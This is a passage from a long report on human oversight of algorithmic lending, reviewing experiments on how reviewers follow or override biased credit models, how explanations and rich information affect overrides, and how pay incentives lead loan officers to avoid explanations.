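A bank still needs reviewers even when a senior manager is accountable overall. The manager's new rule would not help a man with a severance payment or parents on leave, whose problems are too unusual to show up in her reports. Someone has to read those files and have the power to make an exception. A senior manager might also hire reviewers mainly to prove that she took reasonable steps, and give them too little time to do the job. The test in the British data law of 2025 is whether a person was meaningfully involved in a particular decision, so a lender that automates may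 have to meet both that test and the reasonable-steps test.

The two kinds of responsibility require different explanations. To answer for a single refusal, the reviewer needs to know which data and rules produced it and whether the data were correct, and he must be able to give his own reasons for agreeing. An explanation such as "Use of credit: 20 points, no limit on record" would be a good start.

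A manager who answers for the system could read thousands of such explanations and still be unable to justify it. She has to explain why the bank chose this model over a simpler one, what the validators found and what she did about it, how the cutoffs were set, and how often the system refuses people who would have repaid. The last question is the hardest because the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. The bank could have reviewers check a sample of refusals, and it could also lend to some of the refused applicants and record who repays. Feature attributions can help her if someone adds them up across many applicants, for example to show that a missing limit often lowers scores by 40 points, but one applicant's attributions are almost no help in judging whether the bank should be using the model.

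The explanations also go to different readers. The refused applicant receives the reasons for her own case, while the board and the supervisor receive the justification of the system, usually in confidence. She could therefore get an accurate letter and have no way of finding out that the bank's examiner had already criticised the scorecard.

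## The European Commission's experiment on overseeing biased advice

A reviewer with the authority to reject a model's advice may still follow unfair advice or reject fair advice. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, tested both possibilities in 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that the professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, and that their own preferences affected their choices whichever advice they received.

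### Applicants, models and deciders

The researchers wanted the decisions to affect real people, so they first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant played a trust game that represented repaying a loan. In the game, a banker lends the applicant 100 points, a project turns them into 300, and the applicant decides how many of the 300 to give back, if any. On average, applicants gave back 108. For the hiring half of the study, the same people added up numbers for five minutes.

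The team then trained two models for each sector to predict which applicants would do best. Both were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The discriminatory model used age, education, income, an "interview score", gender and nationality, and the fair one left out gender and nationality. The team had first tried to correct the bias statistically, but could not do so for gender and nationality at the same time. The interview score came from a short questionnaire about the applicant's motivation and confidence, not from an interview.

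Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Among the bankers, 225 decided alone, 239 had advice from the fair model and 241 from the discriminatory one. A banker earned €4.30 per 100 points that one of their chosen applicants gave back.

Before choosing, the professionals stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. The researchers then told those with a discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and that they were free to ignore it, a frank warning that few reviewers in a bank would get.

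### The plus and minus signs

The advice came with an explanation based on LIME, the feature-attribution method described earlier. Each characteristic carried a grade from −− to ++, and an overall grade stood at the bottom. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), gives an example:

| Characteristic | Applicant A | Applicant B |
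|---|---|---|
| Gender | Man (++) | Woman (−−) |
| Age | 18–34 (+) | 35–54 (=) |
| Nationality | German (+) | Italian (−) |
| Education | Middle (=) | Low (=) |
| Income | High (++) | High (++) |
| Interview score | Low (−) | Low (−) |
| Overall grade | + | − |

The signs showed that gender accounted for the largest difference between the two. The fair model gave no grades for gender or nationality.

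The signs also misled people about how the models worked. A list of pluses and minuses looks like a sum, but a random forest can account for how characteristics combine. In later interviews, participants said people were better than AI at seeing such connections. Gaudeul and colleagues think the LIME display encouraged this belief and that AI might in fact be better at it than people.

### Weak advice with a visible effect

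The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the advice. The team had predicted that people would follow the fair model more often, but people did not.

The bankers' choices were no more profitable with advice than without it:

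| Bankers' condition | Average points returned by the chosen applicants | Average if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 109 | – |
| Fair model | 107 | 115 |
| Discriminatory model | 110 | 120 |

Picking applicants at random would have returned about 108 points. The right-hand column probably overstates the models' performance, because the team had trained them on the same group of applicants. Still, it shows that the discriminatory advice was worth more to a banker than the fair advice, which creates an awkward incentive.

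Without advice, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The conference paper reports that this preference disappeared with advice from the fair model and became a preference for men with advice from the discriminatory one. In the full report, the reversal is clearer among male professionals than female ones. The discriminatory model also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, while the fair model did not remove the German professionals' bias against them.

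People mostly ignored the advice, but even a weak influence could have been enough to reverse the original preference, which was only about four percentage points.

However, the bankers who decided alone did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income. The initial preference for women therefore came mainly from the human resources staff, so the reversal is weaker evidence about loan officers than the headline result suggests.

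### Did people use the advice selectively?

Professionals who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often. This link was about equally strong whether the professionals received no advice, fair advice or discriminatory advice.

The team tested for a danger that the economist T. A. Khan had suggested, that an unbiased model could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman's work would be worth 7 and a man's 6, and an employer would give up almost 2 points to hire a man. With an accurate prediction, he hires the man, because the gap is only 1 point. Without it, he might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman, because a gap of 3 points is more than he will give up. The experiment found no sign that advice strengthened people's preferences in this way.

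The same result weakens one of the Commission's claims about the study. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a summary by the JRC's policy unit, reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences. Overseers did depart from fair advice in ways that matched their preferences. But if they had accepted advice only when it suited them, they would have chosen their preferred type more often with advice than without it, and they did not. A simpler reading is that people kept their existing preferences and also gave the advice a little weight.

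Professionals who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it than the others. A bank that asks its reviewers to record whether the score influenced them should therefore treat the answers with caution. The professionals also rated the two models as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

### What the participants said about their employers

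The team interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with seven of them. These were volunteers, so their views may not be typical, but they help to explain the choices.

Several participants said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One asked whose perspective the AI was supposed to take, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination by AI.

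Although participants had already seen the signs, they also asked for better explanations, with finer grades and the reasons behind them. Some wanted explanations partly to reassure themselves that their decision was right. Such explanations could make reviewers more confident without making them more likely to notice mistakes.

### How far the results apply to lending

Unlike a real loan, the trust game tested applicants' generosity rather than their ability to keep up payments, because every applicant had 300 points, worth €12.90, and could easily repay. Knowledge of income, debt and default was therefore of little use, which may be why the bankers did no better than chance.

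The professionals also had to choose one applicant from each pair. A lender normally compares each application with a cutoff and can accept or refuse both applicants. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality, which may have drawn more attention to these characteristics than a normal loan file would.

Perhaps the biggest difference from real lending is that the professionals saw the same information the discriminatory model used. They could not ask for a bank statement or find a missing credit limit, so the experiment left out the best reason for having a reviewer, which is that a person can find information the model lacks. It shows how people used advice when they could add only their own judgement of the same six facts. Those with the fair model still saw each applicant's gender and nationality, and the team did not test what would happen if a lender hid them.

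The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, because both groups that received advice saw the signs as well as the overall grade. The signs may have made the discriminatory advice more persuasive, made it less persuasive or had no effect.

### A parole experiment with a more hopeful result

An experiment on parole did include this comparison. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no expertise to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. They adapted real criminal records so that each history appeared equally often with each combination of race and sex.

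Every participant made decisions in three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a "fairness explanation". The explanation was a chart of how strongly the AI was biased against an ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias. It described the model's general behaviour, unlike the JRC's signs, which described one applicant's grade. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right only half the time.

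Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. But the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. The gap between male and female candidates fell in much the same way. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but describe the improvement over advice alone as marginal.

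This conclusion has a serious problem. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. Someone deciding alone judged only four candidates of each race, so a single mistake changed their accuracy for that race by 25 percentage points. The researchers ignored the direction of each participant's accuracy gap between races, so chance errors could not cancel out across participants.

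Imagine a participant with no bias at all who is right 60% of the time, whoever the candidate is. Chance alone would produce these average gaps:

| Condition | Decisions | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| With advice | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

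The reported gaps are no larger than an unbiased person would show. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but this arithmetic suggests that they could explain the whole fall in the accuracy gaps. Their other measures of bias also ignore direction and have the same weakness.

Even if the effect is real, the charts did not significantly reduce how often people agreed with the AI, and they made the system harder to use. Participants correctly identified the direction of the bias only 60% of the time. The experiment gives some reason to test this kind of explanation on loan officers, with equal numbers of decisions in each condition, but it does little to offset the JRC's results.

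### Which conditions of oversight failed

The choice was the JRC's professionals' to make, so they had full power to change the outcome. They had only partial access to the relevant facts. They knew what kind of model they had, but they never learned how their earlier choices turned out and could not look beyond the six characteristics.

The condition of fitting intentions was the most clearly unmet. Most professionals gave gender and nationality at least some importance, the payments rewarded returns rather than fairness, and the interviewees put their employers first. The AI Act's oversight rules barely address this condition.

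Self-control is harder to assess. Professionals who decided alone were about four percentage points less likely to choose a foreigner over a compatriot, even after the analysis accounted for their stated preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as unconscious bias. Someone who intends to be fair but is unconsciously biased lacks self-control more than good intentions.

The difference affects the remedy. The European Commission's project page distinguishes "hard" interventions, which restrict badly intentioned uses of AI, from "soft" ones, which help people who mean well. A lender may well need both, because the same reviewer can have both acknowledged and unacknowledged preferences.

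### Override rules, feedback and monitoring

Gaudeul and colleagues propose changes to the whole arrangement instead of relying on better individuals:

- Organisations should examine whether their own norms lead staff to discriminate.
- Staff should have guidance on when, why and how to override a model, and should give reasons when they do.
- Someone should review the overrides for patterns that favour one group.
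- Staff should learn how their decisions turned out and see data on their own biases.
- Organisations should test the final decisions for fairness, after people have intervened, as well as the model.

Guidance on overrides would be most useful if it tied them to facts the model lacks. A reviewer could then depart from a score because the applicant's credit limit is missing from her record, but not because of a general feeling about her. A lender that reviewed only overrides would still miss the cases where reviewers agreed with discriminatory advice, so it would also need the audits of agreements that Darapaneni and colleagues suggest.

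The experiment most strongly supports monitoring final decisions, because a preference of 54% to 46% cannot be seen in one person's work. Even if all 12 pairs had consisted of a woman and a man, the preference would have meant choosing about 6.5 women on average instead of 6. The researchers could detect it only by combining thousands of choices.

The EDPS calls human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. This standard demands more than the presence of a reviewer. The professionals with the discriminatory model would not meet it, although they had all the authority they needed. To apply the standard, a lender has to know, or at least estimate, the gender and nationality of its applicants, including those it refuses, even if it keeps this information from the model and the reviewer.

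## Field experiments with loan evaluators at a microloan company

The professionals in the European Commission's experiment saw only the facts that the discriminatory model had used, so they had little chance of catching its mistakes. Two papers study microloans, which are very small loans that employees called evaluators assess one by one. They report that explanations did help evaluators correct a model's errors, but only when the evaluators also had plenty of information about the applicant.

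### Information and explanations together

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had, whether a person and the machine made decisions jointly, and whether the machine's output came with an explanation. They then compared the joint decisions with the machine's own.

Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had a large amount of information but no explanations, or explanations but little information. When they had both explanations and a large amount of information, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate.

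Lu and Zhang draw on dual-process theories of reasoning, which hold that people mostly judge by intuition and think carefully only when something prompts them to. A detailed file may contain a fact that the machine has misjudged, but nothing in it shows the evaluator where to look. Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning benchmark on the same recorded facts, and attributes the officers' difficulty with these facts partly to limited attention. Without a detailed file, an explanation can make the evaluator suspicious of a fact that he cannot check.

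Evaluators who had both reconsidered their first impressions. They connected features they had just noticed with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections exposed the machine's mistakes. For example, an evaluator might learn that a low income counted against an applicant, then connect it with a job the applicant started last month.

Lu and Zhang recommend leaving borderline cases to machines and having people re-examine cases with inconsistent features. German banks do almost the reverse by sending the yellow cases to analysts. Borderline and inconsistent cases overlap, since strong facts that point in opposite directions can cancel out to a middling score. But the man with the severance payment had an inconsistent combination of no income and a large sum of money, and he got a red light. A bank that followed this advice would need to refer files with conflicting contents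 as well as those with scores close to the cutoff.

The combination of information and explanations also narrowed the gap between the sexes, which Lu and Zhang attribute to the same rethinking. Women may not have benefited from this. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's overview of his own research, describes another microlending study in which evaluators favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of what they believed about women as borrowers. In a simulation, removing either bias made the allocation of loans fairer and the platform more profitable. Careful rethinking could plausibly reduce the bias that comes from beliefs, because an evaluator who examines an applicant's particular circumstances has less need to rely on beliefs about her sex, but it would not obviously change a preference.

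### Which recommendations the evaluators rejected

Wang, Zhang and Lu's *The Power of Disagreement* (2026) focused on overrides. Evaluators first decided each application on their own, as the EDPS suggests, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The experiment's four scenarios differed in whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale, meaning the main factors behind its recommendation.

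The editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone in all four scenarios. However, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* reports that disclosing the rationale increased the benefit of working together when information was rich and decreased it when information was limited. A lender that gives reviewers explanations when it has little information about an applicant could therefore make their decisions worse.

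In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu described how the evaluators used the rationale. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. With disclosure, evaluators overrode the algorithm more selectively, but not much more often. They wrongly refused fewer qualified applicants, without significantly increasing the approvals that ended in default.

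The evaluators were guided by "self-contradiction" in the algorithm's reasons. Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing a shopkeeper and cites three main factors: high existing debt, a perfect repayment record and rising sales. The last two seem to support approval. An evaluator with a rich file can check whether the debt paid for the stock behind the rising sales, in which case the algorithm may have counted a sign of growth as a sign of distress. An evaluator with a thin file can see the contradiction but cannot resolve it, which may be why disclosure did harm in those cases.

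Evaluators were more likely to reject recommendations that contained such contradictions, and these rejections were more likely to improve the outcome. Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm when they generally judged applications differently from it, but this did not improve the joint decisions, and too much disagreement made them worse. The researchers controlled who saw the rationale but did not assign the contradictions, so the evidence that disclosure helped is more direct than the evidence about why it helped.

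An explanation may also help by showing what a model leaves out. The editors' introduction describes experiments on demand forecasting by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people tend to give an algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they have information it didn't use, so they follow it too closely when their own knowledge is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used was enough to reduce this tendency. A credit reviewer who knew that a model didn't include severance payments would have a specific reason to depart from its prediction.

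### Whether the papers share a company and data

The two papers may describe the same experiment. Zhang and Lu worked on both, the same Chinese research grant supported both, and both study microlending by varying the amount of information and the presence of explanations. But the published summaries do not name the lender or confirm that the data are the same. Until someone shows that the samples are separate, it is safer to treat the papers as a single source of evidence.

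Lu and Zhang found that evaluators with only rich information, or only explanations, could not improve on the machine, while Wang and colleagues found some benefit in every scenario. The results may differ because Lu and Zhang's main result is about defaults, whereas Wang and colleagues counted correct approvals and correct refusals. An evaluator who reverses a mistaken refusal of a good applicant clearly improves the second measure but may have little effect on the first. In both papers, evaluators did best with rich information and an explanation together.

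### How selective an override has to be

The importance of selectivity follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse, and 100 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each correct 40 of the mistakes, but they differ in how often they overturn a recommendation that was right:

| | Unselective reviewer | Selective reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
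| Right recommendations overridden | 90 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 60 | 60 |
| New mistakes | 90 | 9 |
| Total errors | 150 | 69 |

The unselective reviewer catches as many of the model's mistakes as the selective one, but the lender would do better to ignore him and accept its 100 errors.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let the model be wrong in *w* cases and right in *r* cases, and let the reviewer override a share *p* of the wrong ones and a share *q* of the right ones. The number of errors after the review is:

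w(1 − p) + rq

This is smaller than the original *w* only if *wp* is greater than *rq*, which means:

p / q > r / w

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are correct. In the example, the unselective reviewer is correct in 40 of 130 overrides, and the selective reviewer in 40 of 49. Equivalently, the override rate on wrong recommendations, divided by the rate on right ones, must exceed the ratio of right to wrong recommendations, which is 9 in the example. The unselective reviewer overrides wrong recommendations only 4 times as often as right ones (40% against 10%), while the selective reviewer does so 40 times as often (40% against 1%).

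The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. If the model were wrong in only 20 cases out of 1,000, the ratio would rise to 49. The selective reviewer, with the same skill as before, would correct 8 mistakes and introduce about 10. If a bank replaces its scorecard with a better model, reviewers who used to help could begin to do slight harm, even though they work just as carefully.

Contradictions in the rationale can help a reviewer meet the condition. Suppose they appear in 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and in 90 of the 900 right ones. Of the 150 files with contradictions, 40% then contain a mistake, compared with 10% of all files. But overriding all 150 would leave 40 mistakes and create 90 new ones, for a total of 130, compared with 100 if the reviewer overrode none. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to read the file closely before deciding whether to override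 the recommendation.

This arithmetic treats every error as equally serious, but lenders do not. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) describes a microloan platform that charges about 18% interest a year. If such a lender earns 180 on a repaid one-year loan of 1,000 and loses the full 1,000 on a default, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 1,000 ÷ 1,180, or about 85%. To profit from reversing refusals, this lender would need to be right far more than half the time. Applicants are harmed by mistaken refusals, so they would set a lower threshold.

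### Earlier experiments with less favourable results

Older experiments were less encouraging. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had members of the public predict outcomes in lending and pretrial release with help from a risk model. They tried several ways of presenting the model's prediction, but participants could not reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own with any of them, and did not adjust their reliance on the model to its performance. People who cannot tell good advice from bad will struggle to override a model selectively. These participants did not evaluate loans for a living, though, so the result is stronger evidence about untrained people than about a bank's analysts.

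That objection does not apply to *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), in which Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with three professional fraud analysts who review purchases for an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score below 500, rejects those above 617 and sends most of the rest to an analyst, much as the lender in the earlier example refers applicants who score between its two cutoffs.

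The analysts reviewed 500 past purchases in each of seven conditions. Three conditions added a genuine feature attribution to the fraud score, and two added a sham explanation that listed random or irrelevant features. The main measure was the share of revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions:

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
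| Data and fraud score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP (a Shapley method) | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster. Adding explanations slowed them down again without significantly changing the losses, and genuine explanations did no better than sham ones. Yet the analysts were certain of 36% of their decisions with LIME explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

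An earlier study of the same retailer found that explanations restored much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. That study used an artificial sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the true fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, and measured the cost of each mistake instead of accuracy. This change was important because, at that fraud rate, someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud.

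The experiment had only three analysts, who received no feedback on their decisions and saw the conditions in a fixed order, with one of the genuine explanations first and the shams last. Still, it complicates the microloan findings, because the analysts had both explanations and rich information. They could see addresses, the items in the basket, the buyer's device and the account history. Rich information alone therefore can't explain why the microloan evaluators succeeded.

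Part of the answer may be that the fraud analysts saw only purchases on which the model was uncertain, the type of case Lu and Zhang would leave to the machine. The analysts saw a middling score and no recommendation to approve or reject, so they could not look for a confident recommendation that conflicted with the model's reasons. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that explanations may be less clear-cut for such cases. They also suggest that the model may have picked up the same signals as the analysts, in which case its reasons would have added little to what the analysts already knew.

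*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) examines how much an explanation adds to what people can already work out. In a reanalysis of earlier experiments, explanations reliably helped people detect deception, which they were bad at without help. Explanations did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they offered hardly any information that people lacked. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps.

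A credit task in *OpenHEXAI* (2024) fits this pattern. Participants judged applications from German credit, a standard dataset of old loan records. They were right 50% of the time on their own and between 55% and 76% of the time with help from a model. Participants who saw explanations from either of two feature-attribution methods, one of them a Shapley method, were more accurate than both unaided participants and the model alone. Those who saw only the model's predictions did not outperform both. This is direct evidence that explanations can help people correct a model's errors, but participants who started at 50% had a lot of room to improve. On a second task, where people also began with little skill, help from the model generally made no significant difference to accuracy.

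### A slider for trade creditors

The reviewer's own knowledge can matter even when a model gives no reasons. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit, which in effect makes them lenders. The firms used an information company, Credit2B, to assess nearly 500,000 customers. Credit2B's neural network produced a credit score and a recommended credit line for each customer.

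The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for moving the recommended credit line up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half saw the recommendations as before. Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model than they had before, and this increase was 18% larger than in the other group. They shifted credit between customers without lending more overall, and their increases to credit lines were much larger on average than their cuts.

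The customers of suppliers with the slider later had better payment behaviour and credit scores. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque customers, which were private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For private firms on social media, the extra discretion made no detectable difference, presumably because the model could already use what they posted. Lenders have traditionally considered all such small firms hard to assess from a distance, so better data has apparently made discretion less useful for many of them.

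Suppliers also used the slider on customers they were competing for. Credit risk got worse for these customers, but orders increased. An override that looks like a mistake in terms of credit risk can therefore be a deliberate choice to accept more risk for more sales. To judge its reviewers, a lender has to know whether they were trying to reduce risk or increase sales.

The experiment was short and covered only trade credit, and Costello served on an advisory board of the company that supplied the model. But random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that discretion can help where people have information the model lacks. The microloan evaluators instead improved on their model by reading the available facts more carefully, and explanations are more likely to help with that kind of reading than with the use of private knowledge.

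### How anyone knows that a refusal was wrong

Lenders cannot easily work out the override ratio, because they have no repayment records for the applicants they refused. A lower default rate does not by itself show that a reviewer improved decisions, because a reviewer can lower it by refusing more people. If a reviewer cuts 100 approvals with 10 defaults to 50 approvals with 3 defaults, the rate falls from 10% to 6%, but 43 people who would have repaid are refused. Lu's statement that evaluators reduced wrongful refusals is therefore more informative than a lower default rate alone would be, but it depends on a sound way to establish or estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid.

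The most direct way to learn whether rejected applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. *Is the Crowd Wise Enough to Recognize Creditworthy Borrowers* studies a crowdfunding platform whose administrators topped up loans that the public had declined to fund. Researchers could then see which of these borrowers repaid. The overall repayment rate was only about 50%, so the method might be expensive for a lender using its own money. A bank could limit the cost by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cutoff, although it would learn little about those much further down.

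Otherwise, researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI age*, a 2026 presentation on online lending, applies a Heckman correction, a statistical method that models how loans came to be funded and uses that model to adjust the repayment estimates. The accuracy of the adjustment depends on its assumptions about how funded and unfunded borrowers differ. If reviewers refuse people for unrecorded reasons, such as a bad feeling during a phone call, the method has to infer the effect of those reasons indirectly.

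### How far the results carry to large banks

The microloan result gives a large bank good reason to run its own trial, but its reviewers might not do as well. One reason is that a bank with long account histories may have a more accurate model than a microlender. Its reviewers would then have fewer errors to find and would need to be more selective.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. According to a presentation of the paper, the lender is one of the ten largest in the American car market and sent each application at random to the machine or to a person. Because the underwriters did not work with the machine, the results do not contradict the microloan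 papers, which found that a person and an algorithm together can beat either alone. But they suggest that a bank should compare its reviewers with full automation as well as with unaided staff.

Workload is another difference. German analysts who decide one or two cases a day have time to resolve a contradiction, while a reviewer with a hundred files might notice it but leave it unresolved. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* uses records of about 146,000 retail loans at one of China's largest national banks. Timestamps show how long officers spent on each application, and an allocation algorithm made some officers busier than others. A bank with such records could check whether explanations still help when officers are busy.

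Rich information may also become less useful when language models help write many of the applications. In another experiment in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, up to 75% of which were written with help from language models. When the share was between 15% and 30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications were so similar that evaluators put in less effort, and both the loan portfolio and access to credit worsened. Polishing the text can remove the details that distinguish one applicant from another, which the evaluators' advantage depends on.

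Customers' trust does not reliably show whether a bank's reviewers are catching errors. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank on investment advice. The special issue's editors report that customers trusted and followed AI-based advice more when a human adviser was involved, but not because they expected better advice. Trust could rise in the same way after a bank added reviewers to its credit decisions, even if those reviewers overrode as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

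## Loan officers whose pay depends on the outcome

The evaluators at the microloan company did not have to ask for the algorithm's reasons, whereas German bank advisers can look up the data behind a red light but seldom do. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan tested whether pay affects this choice. People who earned a bonus for repaid loans sought a model's predictions but avoided its explanations. A study of a Chinese lender found that judging officers partly by defaults made their knowledge of borrowers more useful to the company. Tying pay to repayment may therefore encourage officers to look for facts that predict repayment but discourage them from finding out whether a decision is fair.

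### Predictions with or without reasons

In Rand's (2026) *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They reviewed pairs of unemployed people who each wanted a $10,000 loan for living expenses. The loans were real, and randomly selected participants' answers determined which ones were made. In each pair, an AI model estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. A participant could follow the model and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both.

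One group had a fixed bonus of $0.50. The other earned $1.00 if the borrower repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Chan measured demand by having participants choose whether to see the prediction and whether to see the explanation.

In the plan for the study, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and others could choose whether to see one. Those with a choice first received a hint that the model might use demographic facts, a hint that it might use financial facts, or no hint. A control version replaced race and gender with whether a phone number was odd or even.

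About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. The main differences between groups were:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Skipping the explanation, with a repayment bonus rather than a fixed one | +8.8 percentage points |
| The same, in a condition that drew attention to fairness | About +10 points |
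| The same, with arbitrary details in place of demographic ones | Almost none |
| Funding both borrowers, after an explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk | +7.4 points |

The gap in avoidance also faded when the explanation was framed as purely financial. People with a repayment bonus were therefore avoiding information that could make a profitable choice uncomfortable, rather than extra information in general.

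The 7.4-point rise in overrides was a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies that the override rate went from about 18% to about 26%. Most people who learned that the model had penalised a borrower for race or gender still followed it. Changes in their beliefs about the model's accuracy did not explain the rise, so those who overrode it seem to have objected to its use of race or gender.

The participants in the online experiment were not professional lenders, and a dollar bonus is a poor substitute for a banker's salary. But experience may not remove the problem. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) found that incentive pay skewed how even trained loan officers with long careers judged credit risk.

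Some overrides may also not have helped the borrower. If the prediction was right, an unemployed person would owe $10,000 they could not repay. The experiment shows how willing people were to act on evidence of unfairness, but it does not show how well they corrected the model's mistakes.

### An explanation worth more than people thought

Chan left fairness out of a second experiment. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI model had rated as high-risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They stated how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a full-time professional certificate.

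This news made the explanation more valuable, because participants could find out only from the explanation whether the gap had caused the rating. If it had, the model had probably treated a harmless fact as a sign of risk, and they could discount its warning; otherwise, they had no such reason to doubt it. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only after a short tutorial had taken them through this reasoning.

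The microloan results suggest that explanations help reviewers most when they have a detailed file, but these reviewers may also be the least likely to think they need one. A reviewer who knows about an applicant's severance payment might think he already understands the case and never check whether the model counted the applicant as having no income. Reviewers can make this mistake in good faith, and a bank could try to prevent it with training.

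### The reviewer who did not look

Suppose the lender in the earlier example puts its explanations behind a button. The reviewer sees a score of 580 and refuses the card without pressing the button. If he had pressed it, he would have read "no limit on record". When his manager asks why he missed the error, he can truthfully say he did not know about it. The lender can also say that it made an explanation available.

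Behavioural economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for the way uncertainty lets people act selfishly and still appear fair. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) traces the idea to 2007 work by Dana and colleagues on games in which one player decides how to share money with another. The button gives the reviewer this wiggle room. He has access to the relevant facts, one of the four conditions of effective oversight, but his pay gives him a reason not to look at them.

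Other people may not accept the excuse. In another stage of Chan's experiment, participants could give up a little money to reduce someone else's bonus. They imposed penalties equal to 13.3% of earnings on people with a repayment bonus who had accepted biased recommendations. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered.

The experimenter told these participants about the choice. A bank's supervisor would need a log of who opened which explanation to find out, and still could not tell from it whether anyone had read the explanation.

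Explanations can also make onlookers more lenient. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people felt less outrage when an algorithm denied loans to minority applicants than when a person did. They were even more forgiving when they learned how the algorithm had picked up its bias from past data. A lender could therefore reduce criticism by explaining where a bias came from without correcting it.

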